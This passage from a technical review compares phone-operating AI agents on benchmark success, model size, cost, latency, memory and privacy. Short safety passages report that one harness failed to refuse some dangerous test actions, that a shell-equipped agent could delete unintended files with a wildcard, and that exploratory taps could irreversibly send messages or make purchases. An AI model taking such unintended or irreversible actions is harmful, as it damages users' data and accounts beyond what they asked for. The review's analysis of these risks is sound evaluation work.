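|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone settings and system functions | 30 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
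| One app, through the screen | 30 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Phone work that also needs tools | 35 | 28.6 | 48.6 | 74.3 |
| Several apps | 29 | 65.5 | 44.8 | 65.5 |
| All | 124 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

PhoneHarness passed 16 more tasks than Seed2.0-Pro did alone. It passed 16 more of the tasks that need tools, 4 more on system functions and 4 fewer inside one app. Tasks went into the tools category if their expected solution included a command or tool, such as generating a document and emailing it, so an agent with tools unsurprisingly did better there. The loss of four tasks out of 30 could be chance. It could also come from splitting the work, because the screen model sees only the instructions the controller passes on.

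The choice of controller model mattered about as much as the harness. With the same screen model, PhoneHarness scored 74.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the controller and 57.3% with HY3-preview. The lower score was below what Seed2.0-Pro achieved without the harness. PhoneHarness also relies on a connected computer for its language models, screen control and tools such as email and document processing, so its results show the value of mixing routes but not that a phone could do so without a computer.

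### Function calls from a very small model

Function calling is much less demanding than reading a screen. The model gets a list of functions and a request as text, then writes a call in a fixed format, such as one to turn on the flashlight. It doesn't need to process images or keep track of earlier screens, so a very small model can do it.

Google's FunctionGemma has 270 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the small 3-billion-parameter GUI agents. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) presents a demo, Mobile Actions, in which a tuned version of the model turns requests into function calls without an internet connection. The seven functions create a calendar event, create a contact, show a place on a map, send an email, open the Wi-Fi settings, turn the flashlight on, and turn it off.

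Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, tested how well this carries over to other functions. They wrote a list of 15, including phone calls, text messages, screen brightness, screenshots and opening apps, and had a larger model generate about 9,500 example requests with correct answers. They trained FunctionGemma on most of these and kept 965 for testing. The table shows the percentage of requests that each version got right.

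| Version of FunctionGemma | Google's 7 functions | The 15 other functions | The 15 others, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 58.8 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Tuned on Google's 7 | 90.3 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Tuned on the 15 others | 60.2 | 76.5 | 100.0 |
| Tuned on both | 82.3 | 76.5 | 96.0 |

Google's tuned model did worse than the untuned model on the new list of functions. On requests to turn on the flashlight, the tuned model got 95.3% right when the list included Google's function for this, but only 6.8% right with the new list, where the equivalent function has a slightly different name. Some requests also asked for other actions, which makes them harder. The model seems to have learned particular function names more than the general skill of choosing from a list. An assistant would need that skill to work with whatever functions a newly installed app offers.

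The 100% score depends on a generous rule. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee accepted function calls that omitted some settings the phone could fill in by default, such as whether to use the dial pad, which is reasonable because the phone would usually still do the right thing. But they also let the model omit any other optional field, and they listed the text of an SMS as optional, so a function call that sends an empty message to the right number would pass. Accuracy on SMS requests rose from 29.8% to 100% under this rule, so the share of all requests that would satisfy a user is probably between the two overall scores of 76.5% and 100%.

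These scores also resemble action matching more than a state check, because the researchers compared each call with a stored answer rather than checking the phone. The test requests came from the same generator as the training requests, but real users phrase things less neatly and leave out details.

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee ran the model on a phone in a separate demo. On a Pixel 8 Pro, a request took about 13 seconds: about nine to read the prompt and produce the call, two to carry it out, and two to write a reply. They timed only a handful of requests, running a compressed version of the model on the phone's main processor, and did not report that version's accuracy.

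The delay probably comes more from the demo than from the model's size. Zheng and colleagues report that FunctionGemma reads 1,916 tokens per second and writes 142 on the main processor of a Pixel 7 Pro, an older phone. At those speeds, reading a 1,000-token prompt and writing a 50-token call would take less than a second.

Even a fast and accurate version of FunctionGemma could not delete the video, because neither list includes a function for deleting a file.

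### Which apps offer functions

Android and iOS each have a system that lets apps offer functions to an assistant. Android's is called AppFunctions. A developer marks a function in the app's code, Android adds it to an index, and an assistant with the right permission can find it and call it. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives examples such as creating a task, searching emails and adding items to a shopping list. A file manager could offer file deletion in the same way.

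AppFunctions requires Android 16 or later. In May 2026, Google's assistant Gemini had access only in a private preview with selected testers, and Google wrote that a "limited number of apps" could use the full system. McCullough says that Gemini can use functions in Samsung's photo gallery and in calendar, notes and task apps on devices from several manufacturers.

Until recently, Siri could use Apple's App Intents system only for a limited set of subjects, such as calendars and reminders, according to TWiT.tv's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), which also gives a cap of about 40 actions per app. Any app can now define its own actions in the test versions of iOS 27.3, according to Quintet's *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes* (2026). Developers can test these actions internally, but the App Store will not accept them until spring (Levytam, *Apple Opens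 Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, 2026).

Neither company appears to have published a count of the apps that support its system. Two other figures count different things. The 114 apps on Google's list are ones that Google lets Gemini operate through the screen, although some, such as Microsoft Word, don't support it yet. Rao (2026), in *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*, reports more than 50 "connected apps", but these are links to services such as OpenTable and are separate from AppFunctions.

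Not every agent can call these functions, either. On Android, the calling app needs a special permission. According to a developer's question to Apple, one third-party app cannot call another's intents directly, and Siri or Apple's Shortcuts app has to do it. An independent company could therefore build an agent that taps through apps on a test phone but cannot call their functions.

### Coverage, steps and safety

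| | Gestures | Shell commands | Named functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Nearly any app, if the phone allows it | Files, settings and some stored data, with special access | Only what a developer has offered |
| Steps to delete the video | 7 | 3 | 1, if the function exists |
| Safety advantage | The user can watch, and the app's own warnings appear | The log records exactly what the agent ran | The agent can't go beyond what the function allows |
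| Safety risk | A misplaced tap can press the wrong button | One command can affect many files without warning | A wrong argument can take effect without appearing on a screen |

Android Authority's *Why Android and iOS will never be enough for an AI-first smartphone* (2026) criticises AppFunctions for limiting agents to the functions that app developers choose to offer. That restriction is useful for safety. If a file manager's delete function accepts one file at a time and asks the user to confirm, an agent that makes a mistake can do only limited damage. The same agent with shell access could run `rm` on everything in the folder.

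AndroidWorld might not detect that an agent had deleted extra files, because its published check for deleting a file tests only whether the target is gone. An agent that taps the screen would have to select the extra files and confirm their deletion, but a shell agent could remove them with one careless wildcard, a symbol that makes a command apply to every matching file. A benchmark that allows shell commands therefore needs stricter checks for unintended changes than one that allows only taps.

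Li and colleagues tested whether PhoneHarness would refuse dangerous actions, using an exploratory set of 30 safety tasks. It refused 80% to 90% of them, depending on which models were paired. With DeepSeek V4 in control, the refusal rate was 80.0% with one screen model and 86.7% with another, a difference of two tasks that may be chance. Even the best pairing failed to refuse one dangerous action in ten.

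## Cloud models and what the scores leave out

Most of the highest-scoring phone agents use models on remote servers, and only their taps reach the phone. Anyone who wants an agent that runs on the phone itself has reason to doubt that these scores apply. The case against them goes like this:

1. The best scores come from models that are too large to run on a phone.
2. A success rate leaves out time, money, memory, energy, privacy and whether the agent works offline.
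3. An agent that taps its way through an app calls a model at every step, so these costs grow with the length of the task.
4. A high score therefore does not show that an agent could run on a phone.

A success rate that ignores memory and speed can't show that an agent fits on a phone. This omission matters more when models are larger and tasks take more calls, so developers could mostly ignore it if the leading models were small and each task took a single call.

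### Model size and AndroidWorld scores

By January 2026, developers had submitted about 40 systems to AndroidWorld's public leaderboard, which ranks them by success rate. The table shows the highest score, in per cent, at several model sizes, where B stands for a billion parameters. The developers reported these scores themselves.

| Model size | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | MAI-UI-2B | 49.1 |
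| 7B to 9B | AutoGLM-Mobile (9B) | 80.2 |
| 32B | MobileUse-v2 with Hammer-UI-32B | 75.0 |
| 72B | K²-Agent, with a 7B model for execution | 76.7 |
| 235B | MAI-UI-235B | 76.7 |
| Undisclosed | AGI-0 | 97.4 |

All seven systems that scored above AutoGLM-Mobile relied at least partly on models of undisclosed size, such as Claude or Gemini. They were also all harnesses, so their lead may not come from model size alone.

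The MAI-UI models give a cleaner comparison because they belong to one family. The 2B version scored 49.1%, the 8B 70.7%, the 32B 73.3% and the 235B 76.7%. The score rose 21.6 points from 2B to 8B but only 6.0 points, or about seven tasks, from 8B to 235B, a 29-fold increase in size.

Small models have improved since then. H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026) reports 71% for 4B and 9B models, up from 58% for the previous generation. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B scored 67.2% when Lim and colleagues re-ran it. Larger models still score higher. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 85.1% for H Company's Holo4-27B in September 2026.

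A model's parameters take about 1 GB per billion at 8 bits each, or half that at 4 bits, before counting working memory. Even at 4 bits, a 27B model needs at least 13.5 GB and a 235B model nearly 120 GB. *OpenPhone* (Jiang and Huang, 2025) counts only models of 4B or less as truly on-device and calls the burden of a 7B model prohibitive for current smartphones. *EcoAgent* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that ran a 7B model directly on a phone. The models with the highest scores are too large to run on a phone under either limit.

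Holo3.1's largest version, 35B-A3B, uses only about 3B of its 35B parameters for each token. This makes it faster, but the device must still store all 35B, so the "3B" in the name can mislead readers about how much memory the model needs. H Company recommends a Mac with 36 GB of memory for it.

The advantage of large models is much greater outside AndroidWorld. On AndroidDaily's commercial apps, for example, MAI-UI-8B completed 9.7% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 62.0%. Larger models do get the best scores, and size matters most on harder tasks, but models that might fit on a phone can now complete about two thirds of AndroidWorld's short tasks.

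### Benchmarks that count time and money

The AndroidWorld paper reports that M3A took an average of 3.9 minutes per task, or 2.5 minutes without screenshots, and that agents built on large models took about three times as long as people. But the public leaderboard has no column for time, cost or energy, so a system that took an hour per task could still rank first.

Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2025) included time and cost in their phone benchmark, *SPA-Bench*. They ran 11 agents on up to 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps and recorded seven measures. One is the step ratio, the number of steps the agent took divided by the number a human annotator took. The table gives results for six of the agents, all using GPT-4o, on 150 English tasks, each within a single app.

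| Agent | Success rate (%) | Step ratio | Seconds per step | Dollars per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 64.0 | 0.92 | 19.3 | 0.092 |
| T3A | 48.7 | 1.04 | 9.6 | 0.116 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 43.3 | 1.05 | 56.1 | 0.067 |
| SeeAct | 39.3 | 1.60 | 41.2 | 0.046 |
| AppAgent | 34.0 | 1.33 | 26.5 | 0.014 |
| AutoDroid | 32.7 | 1.10 | 34.0 | 0.008 |

M3A completed the most tasks, T3A was the fastest per step, and AutoDroid was the cheapest. At M3A's per-step rates, a ten-step task would take more than three minutes and cost 92 cents. Chen and colleagues doubt that people would wait that long, or pay several dollars, for something they could do themselves in a few steps.

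The step ratio covers only successful attempts, so extra steps in failed attempts don't count against an agent. It also depends on what counts as a step. M3A's ratio is below 1 partly because it can type a search and press enter in a single action.

SPA-Bench leaves time and cost blank for four fine-tuned models that the researchers hosted themselves, because the models' speed depends on the computer running them and they incur no API charges. Both reasons are sensible, but these agents most resemble ones that would run on a user's own device. The missing figures hardly matter here, because none of the four completed more than 5.3% of the tasks.

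AndroidDaily also has a column for latency, and two desktop projects measure efficiency on OSWorld. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar and colleagues, 2025), people worked out an efficient sequence of actions for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Even the best of 16 agents needed significantly more steps than the human sequences. Most of the waiting came from model calls for planning, reflecting and judging progress. The paper also marks which actions an agent could group into one call, such as typing a file name and pressing enter, which should not require a new screenshot in between.

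*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) ranks desktop agents by score, time and cost together. It runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine and times it from when it receives the instruction until it stops. On 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra with low reasoning effort scored 90.8% and averaged 90 seconds per task. The students who tried OSWorld in 2024 took a median of 112 seconds. An average over 50 tasks is not strictly comparable with a median over the whole benchmark, but the fastest cloud agents clearly no longer take three times as long as people on short desktop tasks.

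A ranking by success alone would also hide large differences in cost and speed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, both scored 91.6% in about 127 seconds per task, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra $0.71. The open-weight model Kimi K3 matched Astra's score at another reasoning setting but took 4.4 times as long. For each benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues identify the agents that no other agent beats on both score and speed, or on both score and cost. None of the three open-weight models they tested was among them.

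Google's *Leaderboard Archive* on Android Developers, which covers models that write Android code, lists the average time and cost of a full run beside each pass rate. AndroidWorld's leaderboard could include the same columns for cloud agents. Memory and battery use are harder to add because they depend on the device, and neither SPA-Bench nor cua-speedrun measures them.

### How costs grow with each step

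If each step takes one model call, twice as many steps mean twice as many calls. The amount the model reads can grow faster than that, because each call may also include a record of earlier steps:

input tokens = n·s + h·n(n − 1)/2

Here n is the number of steps, s is the number of tokens for the current screen, and h is the number of tokens the harness keeps from each earlier step. Yi and colleagues put a typical screenshot at just over 1,400 tokens. If the harness keeps every screenshot, a ten-step task takes about 77,000 input tokens and a twenty-step task about 294,000, nearly four times as many. If it keeps a 100-token summary of each step instead, the totals are about 18,500 and 47,000.

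Less reasoning at each step can make an agent take longer to finish a task. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld at three levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, it averaged 56 steps and 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%. At medium effort, it averaged 32.5 steps and 268 seconds and scored 57.6%. High effort raised the score only slightly, to 59.6%. At low effort, the model repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations.

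Faster connections don't always help either. A typical harness takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. When the researchers cut this to at most 28 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra sometimes received a screenshot taken before the program had reacted. For example, after Astra opened a "Save As" window, the first screenshot did not show it, and Astra requested a second one 5.8 seconds later. These extra waits and calls can cancel out the time saved.

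Costs therefore do grow with every step, but a tap does not always need its own call to a large model. An agent can group actions, use a shell command where one would save steps, or plan several taps in advance. Prices have also fallen. LLM Reference lists a cost of $0.08 for a whole AndroidWorld task with Holo4-27B, which is less than M3A's cost for one step in SPA-Bench. The tasks differ, but a drop of that size weakens the objection about money, though it doesn't help a user who has no connection.

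### The same score wherever the model runs

A defender of AndroidWorld could reply that the benchmark is not a test of hardware. Its checks inspect the phone after the attempt, so the same taps get the same result whether the model runs in a data centre or on the phone. Developers can enter models of any size, and a score of 71% for a 4B model is useful evidence for anyone building a phone agent.

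This reply supports the benchmark, but it doesn't justify citing the top scores as if they applied to phones. A score of 97% from a cloud harness shows that some system can do the tasks, but not how well a model that fits on a phone would do them.

AndroidWorld's stated requirements of 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space cover the simulated phone but not the agent. Hugging Face's *Holo2-4B* page describes a version of the model converted for the iPhone, and the converted model's main component alone takes about 4.4 GB.

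Even a small model's score may not fully carry over to a phone. To fit a model on a device, developers usually compress it by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which can make it less accurate. The loss can be small. H Company reports that compressed versions of its 35B model scored about two points lower on OSWorld than the full version.

Speed is a larger gap. AndroidWorld limits the number of steps but not the time each one takes, so an agent that needs a minute per step can score as well as one that needs a second. On a phone in daily use, a message may arrive or a page may expire during that minute, and the agent then acts on an outdated screen. Models do not reliably work out what has changed. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gave models three shuffled desktop screenshots from one recording, and the best model ordered them correctly 65.1% of the time.

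### What leaves the phone

At nearly every step, an agent that uses a cloud model sends it a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which lists what is on the screen. In the text-message task, the server would receive the recipient's number, the draft, and any earlier messages visible in the conversation. If a notification from the user's bank or doctor appeared, the screenshot would include that too. Sending the accessibility tree instead gives little protection because it contains the same text. Success rates don't measure how much of this data the agent uploads.

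Data handling depends on the provider. H Company says its hosted service logs the time, model and token counts of each request but does not store prompts or responses. It also lets users download its models and says that, in that case, "Screenshots and prompts stay on your network". A user can therefore get privacy without running the model on the phone, for example by running it on a home computer, but the phone then needs a connection to that computer.

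Google is also putting more capable models on phones. In April, it told developers to expect Gemini Nano 4, which runs on the device, on new flagship Android phones later in the year (Android Developers Blog, 2026). It suggested preparing with Gemma 4, a model that can reason and call tools locally. An app with such a model could handle some requests without sending anything to a server. But running an assistant that reads and operates every screen locally is a much heavier job.

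### Dividing the work between phone and server

Some systems keep a small model on the phone and call a large one only when they need it. EcoAgent, by Yi and colleagues, uses a large model to plan and small ones to act. In the text-message task, it would work roughly like this:

1. A cloud model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and the first screen. It writes a full plan in which each step has an expected result, such as "tap the + button" and "a field for the phone number appears".
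2. A small model finds the button on the current screen and taps it.
3. Another small model checks the new screen against the expected result. It also describes the screen in 50 to 150 tokens of text.
4. If the check fails, the cloud model receives the text descriptions and writes a new plan. Otherwise the small models continue with the next step.

The table compares EcoAgent with other systems on AndroidWorld. EcoAgent's tapping model here is OS-Atlas-Pro, with 4B parameters, and its checking model has 2B.

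| System | Success rate (%) | Cloud calls per task | Cloud tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro alone | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| EcoAgent | 27.6 | 1.53 | 3,240 |
| M3A with GPT-4o | 28.4 | 13.39 | 87,469 |
| UGround with a 2B model | 32.8 | 12.21 | 45,192 |

EcoAgent's success rate was within one percentage point of M3A's, with 89% fewer cloud calls and 96% fewer cloud tokens. Because both systems fail often, cloud calls per completed task are a fairer measure than calls per attempt. EcoAgent made about 5.5 calls per completed task (1.53 calls per attempt ÷ a success rate of 0.276), and M3A made about 47.

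Most of the benefit came from the first plan. Adding one planning call raised OS-Atlas-Pro's success rate from 4.3% to 19.0%. Checking the screen and replanning after failures raised it further to 27.6% and used about half a cloud call more per task. This is good evidence that low-level control does not require calling a large model for every tap.

The success rate is low, though. Agent S2, a cloud system that used GPT-4o as M3A did, outscored M3A in the comparison with 54.3%. V-Droid, an 8B model that makes no cloud calls, scored 59.5%, although its developers trained it on AndroidWorld's apps and tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B's much higher score suggests that a newer 2B model could do far better without the cloud.

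EcoAgent also sends less data off the phone, but the first screen still goes to the cloud model, and a short description can contain a diagnosis or a bank balance just as a picture can. Yi and colleagues measured success, cost and speed, but not how much private information the descriptions reveal.

OpenPhone starts a task with a 3B model on the phone and switches to a cloud model if progress checks find problems. Before starting, it estimates how hard the task is and sets when to begin these checks and how often to run them. Each check looks for repeated actions, departures from the expected path and poor action choices. Once the cloud model takes over, it keeps control until the task ends, so the later screens go to the server.

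Jiang and Huang tested OpenPhone on the 138 tasks of AndroidLab, another Android benchmark. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Cloud model | Cloud model alone | With the 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2 | 31.2 |
| None | – | 15.2 |

Jiang and Huang call the loss from sharing the work minimal, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro the combined system completed 13 fewer tasks, or one in six of those that Gemini completed alone. On a sample of tasks, the cloud model still carried out about 65% of the steps, and cloud calls fell by only about 10%. These figures imply that the combined system took nearly 40% more steps in total (0.9 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.4), including the checks on progress. When the small model fails, its steps are often wasted, and the cloud model may have to undo them.

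EcoAgent and OpenPhone were evaluated on different tests, so their success rates are not comparable. The difference in savings still makes sense because EcoAgent gives its small models narrow jobs, such as finding a button, while OpenPhone uses its 3B model to plan and carry out whole tasks, which the model usually can't do.

Jiang and Huang also found that a 7B model took about 50% longer to respond than their 3B model on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, and that a 9B model could not run on that card with enough room for its context. They expect the gap between 3B and 7B to be wider on phones.

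## Running a GUI agent on the phone itself

Jiang and Huang timed their small models on a desktop graphics card. In 2026 several other groups ran GUI agents on phone chips and measured how long a step takes and how much memory and energy it uses.

An agent that operates apps entirely on the phone has to stay within all of the phone's limits at every step. The phone's memory has to hold the model as well as Android and the open apps. Its chip generates text much more slowly than it reads a prompt. The software that runs the model accepts prompts only up to a fixed length, the context limit. Long calculations drain the battery and heat the phone, which then slows down to cool off. EcoAgent and OpenPhone ease these limits by sending part of the work to a server, and FunctionGemma avoids most of them because it doesn't process the screen.

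### Fast reading, slow writing

A language model works in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt, and the chip can process many tokens at once. In decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Recent phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built to run neural networks, which speeds up prefill far more than decode.

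Dong and Jiang (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, measured reading and generation speeds on a Xiaomi 17, which has Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. Qwen3-4B, compressed to 4 bits, read 1,473 tokens per second and generated 17.9, so generating one token took as long as reading about 82.

Memory traffic explains much of the gap. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar 4B model has to load 2.9 GB of parameters for every token it generates, while the NPU on the previous Snapdragon generation has only 8 MB of fast on-chip memory. In prefill, the chip can load a block of parameters once and apply it to hundreds of tokens.

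The model's total time on a task is roughly:

model time ≈ Σₜ (Pₜ + Nₜ · d)

Pₜ is the time to read the prompt at step t, Nₜ is the number of tokens the model generates at that step, and d is the time per generated token. The sum runs over all steps.

T3A, the text-only counterpart of M3A, shows how this adds up. It gives the model a description of the screen taken from the accessibility tree, and its prompts for choosing an action average 11,400 tokens. If the model then generates 100 tokens, one step takes:

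11,400 ÷ 1,473 + 100 ÷ 17.9 ≈ 7.7 + 5.6 ≈ 13 seconds

A 15-step task would take over three minutes, and the real time would be longer. Dong and Jiang measured those speeds on prompts of only 128 tokens. Developers usually fix the context limit when they prepare a model for a phone's NPU, and versions with limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens ran more slowly even on equally long prompts. The estimate also leaves out app response time and T3A's second call at each step, in which the model summarises what the last action did. The summary prompts average 20,700 tokens, so reading one adds at least 14 seconds. With these calls, the 15-step task would take nearly seven minutes.

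Counting both kinds of call, only 59.3% of T3A's requests fit within a 16,000-token limit and 25.8% within an 8,000-token limit, so many of them would not run.

Dong and Jiang shortened T3A's screen descriptions to run it on the phone, and called the result T3A+. At each step it read 4,023 tokens and generated 319, which should take 20.5 seconds according to the formula. They measured 24.2 seconds. Generating text accounts for nearly 18 seconds of the estimate, so shortening the agent's output would save far more time than shortening its input.

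### Choosing an action without writing it out

Dong and Jiang's own agent, DroidPrefill, moves most of the work into the reading phase. Suppose it is sending the text message and has just typed the phone number. The next step would go like this:

1. Code on the phone goes through the accessibility tree and lists the actions that the screen allows, each with a letter: A for tapping the checkmark, B for pressing back, C for declaring the task complete, and so on. It leaves out pointless actions, such as opening an app that is already open.
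2. The code builds a short prompt from the task, the relevant text on the screen, the list of actions and a record of progress. The code keeps this record itself, so the agent needs no summary call.
3. The model reads the prompt. When it finishes, it already has a score for every token it could write next, so the code simply compares the scores of the letters.
4. If the best letter leads the second best by a set margin, and the action is a tap, typing, waiting or opening an app, the phone acts immediately.
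5. Otherwise, the model writes one short line in a fixed format, stating what remains to be done, the evidence on the screen and the letter it chooses.
6. If the action needs text, such as the message itself, a separate call generates only that text.

About a quarter of decisions qualified for the shortcut in the fourth item. In a replay of recorded decisions, these were ready after 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 seconds for the others. The model may still write its line in the background as a check after the phone has acted, so the shortcut saves the user time but does not necessarily reduce computation.

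Keeping the written line short matters more than skipping it. On AndroidWorld's easy tasks, a step took 4.4 seconds with the shortcut and 5.6 without it. When Dong and Jiang let the model reason freely instead of writing the fixed line, a step took 24.1 seconds and the success rate on those tasks fell from 37.7% to 21.3%. By contrast, the success rate of Yang and colleagues' 3B model on AndroidWorld halved without written reasoning. This may be because they had trained their model to reason in writing, whereas Dong and Jiang used Qwen3-4B as released.

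Choosing from a list predates DroidPrefill. *Lightweight Neural App Control* (Christianos, Papoudakis et al., 2024) describes an agent in which a network of 520 million parameters picks the type of action and the element to tap without generating text. A larger model writes text only when an action needs it, which was the case for less than 15% of actions. Christianos and colleagues report an average of 3 seconds per task, but they tested the agent on recordings, including Android in the Wild and AndroidControl, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes.

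A few months later, some of the same researchers built a 3B agent, AppVLM, and tested it online (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025). After training on AndroidControl, it matched 73.9% of the dataset's actions but completed only 11.4% of tasks on AndroidWorld. After further training on its own successful AndroidWorld episodes, it completed 37.8% of the 82 tasks they tested, compared with 41.9% for T3A and 36.6% for M3A, both using GPT-4o. AppVLM took 0.91 seconds per action, while the GPT-4o agents took 4.3 and 11.4. That was a strong result for a small model in early 2025, though AppVLM had been trained on the same task templates it was tested on.

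### What DroidPrefill scored

Dong and Jiang ran the AndroidWorld tasks with two programs that run models on the NPU, Qualcomm's own and the open-source llama.cpp. The table shows success rates in per cent on the 61 easy tasks and the 55 medium and hard ones, and the model's time per step. The last two agents work from screenshots alone.

| Agent | Program | Easy | Medium and hard | Seconds per step |
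|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A+ | Qualcomm | 10.7 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| DroidPrefill | Qualcomm | 23.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| T3A+ | llama.cpp | 13.1 | 5.5 | 34.8 |
| DroidPrefill | llama.cpp | 37.7 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| MAI-UI-2B | llama.cpp | 8.2 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | llama.cpp | 16.3 | 3.6 | 18.6 |

With llama.cpp, DroidPrefill was 85% faster than T3A+ and completed about 27 of the 116 tasks (23%), while T3A+ completed about 11 (9.5%). The paper's headline gain of 24.6% is the difference in percentage points on the easy tasks only. On the harder tasks, DroidPrefill solved about one more than T3A+. Dong and Jiang attribute this small gain to the small model's limited planning ability, which a faster design does not improve.

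The software running the model also mattered, as the same agent and model solved about 23 easy tasks under llama.cpp and 14 under Qualcomm's program. The two programs compress the model differently, but Dong and Jiang caution that their test does not show that compression caused the difference. H Company's compressed 35B model lost only about two points on OSWorld, so each compressed version needs its own test on the software that will run it.

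MAI-UI-2B's score fell the furthest, from the 49.1% its developers reported on AndroidWorld's leaderboard to 4% on the phone, or about 5 of the 116 tasks. Dong and Jiang had shrunk each screenshot to 512 by 512 pixels because the phone took more than 80 seconds to process a full-size one. Small buttons and text are hard to make out at that size. The model was also compressed to 4 bits. A model's leaderboard score from a server can therefore be a very poor predictor of how well it performs on a phone.

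V-Droid also did much worse without its remote model. The EcoAgent paper lists this 8B agent as making no cloud calls and scoring 59.5%, but according to Dong and Jiang, the original version relies on a remote model to update its notes and write text. When they replaced that model with Qwen3-4B on the phone, V-Droid completed about 18 of the 116 tasks (16%).

### Reusing work between steps

Three other systems speed up an existing agent instead of redesigning how it chooses actions.

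*MobiInfer* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) exploits the repetition in an agent's prompts and answers. It puts the text that never changes first, followed by the user's goal and then the current screen, so the phone can store its work on the opening part and reuse it at the next step. It also drafts the predictable parts of an answer and has the model check several tokens at once. It never drafts the name of an action or the coordinates of a tap, because an error there would make the agent press the wrong button.

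*PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reuses work from earlier tasks. The system stores the model's past answers and offers passages from them as drafts. It also predicts the next screen from what followed similar actions in the past, and starts the model on that prediction while the app is still responding. If the real screen differs, it discards that work.

In *MobileExplorer* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), code taps the buttons that seem most relevant to the task while the model is still processing the screen, notes what appears, and then presses back. If that does not restore the original screen, the code goes to the home screen and repeats all the agent's earlier actions. The model receives the notes as hints at the next step.

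The table shows each system's results, with the unaccelerated agent first and the accelerated one second.

| System | Phone | Model | Time in seconds | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobiInfer | Three models | MAI-UI-2B | 85.8 → 39.9 per AndroidWorld task | 58.1 → 57.7, over both models and two sets of tasks |
| MobiInfer | Three models | GELab-Zero-4B | 137.0 → 56.9 per AndroidWorld task | As above |
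| PastForward | Galaxy S26 Ultra | Qwen3-VL-2B | 10.9 → 6.7 per step | 19.4 → 18.1 |
| PastForward | Xiaomi 15 | Qwen3-VL-2B | 15.1 → 9.2 per step | 17.4 → 17.5 |
| MobileExplorer | Galaxy S24 | A 4B Step-GUI model | About 221 → 186 per task | 46.6 → 50.9 |

MobiInfer made tasks 2.4 times faster on average, while the success rate fell by less than one point. The second set of tasks was 111 everyday phone jobs, and the longest sped up the most. With MAI-UI-2B, the time for shopping tasks fell from nearly 14 minutes to about three. The same model completed 42.3% of the 111 tasks before any acceleration, so running on a phone doesn't necessarily make it collapse as it did in Dong and Jiang's test. Chen, Feng and colleagues compressed it to 8 bits, where Dong and Jiang used 4, and they also tested it on different tasks.

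PastForward also speeds up the agent, but the agent still fails about four tasks in five. On the same mix of tasks, three 8B models running on a server completed 43 to 52% before acceleration. Qwen3-VL-2B is a general model, while the models in the other two studies were trained for GUI work, which probably accounts for much of their higher success.

The benefit of reuse depends on how often a user repeats things. Park and colleagues drew 348 tasks from AndroidWorld's 116 templates, with new names and dates each time, so most templates came up more than once. Even when each template ran only once, about 60% of the tokens the model generated were in sequences it had generated before. Predicting screens worked less often. With an 8B model on a server, the prediction matched the real screen at about one step in five.

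MobileExplorer completed 59 tasks and its baseline completed 54, a difference that could be due to chance. MobileExplorer's agent needed 9.2 steps per task instead of 10.9 because the hints helped it avoid some wrong steps. It took 15.9% less time on AndroidWorld, although the paper's abstract gives 23%.

Its method is riskier than the other two. If the agent taps "Send" or "Buy" to see what happens, the back button can't undo it. Repeating earlier actions to recover a screen could also send the same message twice. AndroidWorld's check would probably still pass an agent that did this with a text.

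### Memory, battery and heat

MAI-UI-2B took 3.3 GB of storage and nearly 4 GB of peak memory on a OnePlus 13, more than the usual estimate of about 1 GB per billion parameters at 8 bits. About a third of the weights are tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and phone software often stores these at higher precision. Chen, Feng and colleagues found that the agents they recorded used only 14,162 of the 151,669 entries in the model's vocabulary. They removed most of the rest and kept a fallback for spelling out rare words. Together with MobiInfer's other changes, this cut peak memory to about 2.7 GB.

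Tandem reports the most detailed energy measurements. It uses a Qwen3.5-4B model fine-tuned to answer in about 14 tokens, with no written reasoning, and text prompts averaging 648 tokens. A 15-step task under those conditions is a very different load from T3A's. Compared with llama.cpp on a OnePlus 13T with a Snapdragon 8 Elite, Tandem cut the model's time per step from 1.96 to 1.38 seconds with text and from 5.66 to 4.76 seconds with a screenshot.

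The choice of processor mattered much more than Tandem's improvements did. The next table gives the time and energy for one text step on the same phone without cooling, counting only the energy above what the phone uses when idle.

| Software and processor | Seconds per step | Energy per step (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem, NPU | 1.24 | 10.1 |
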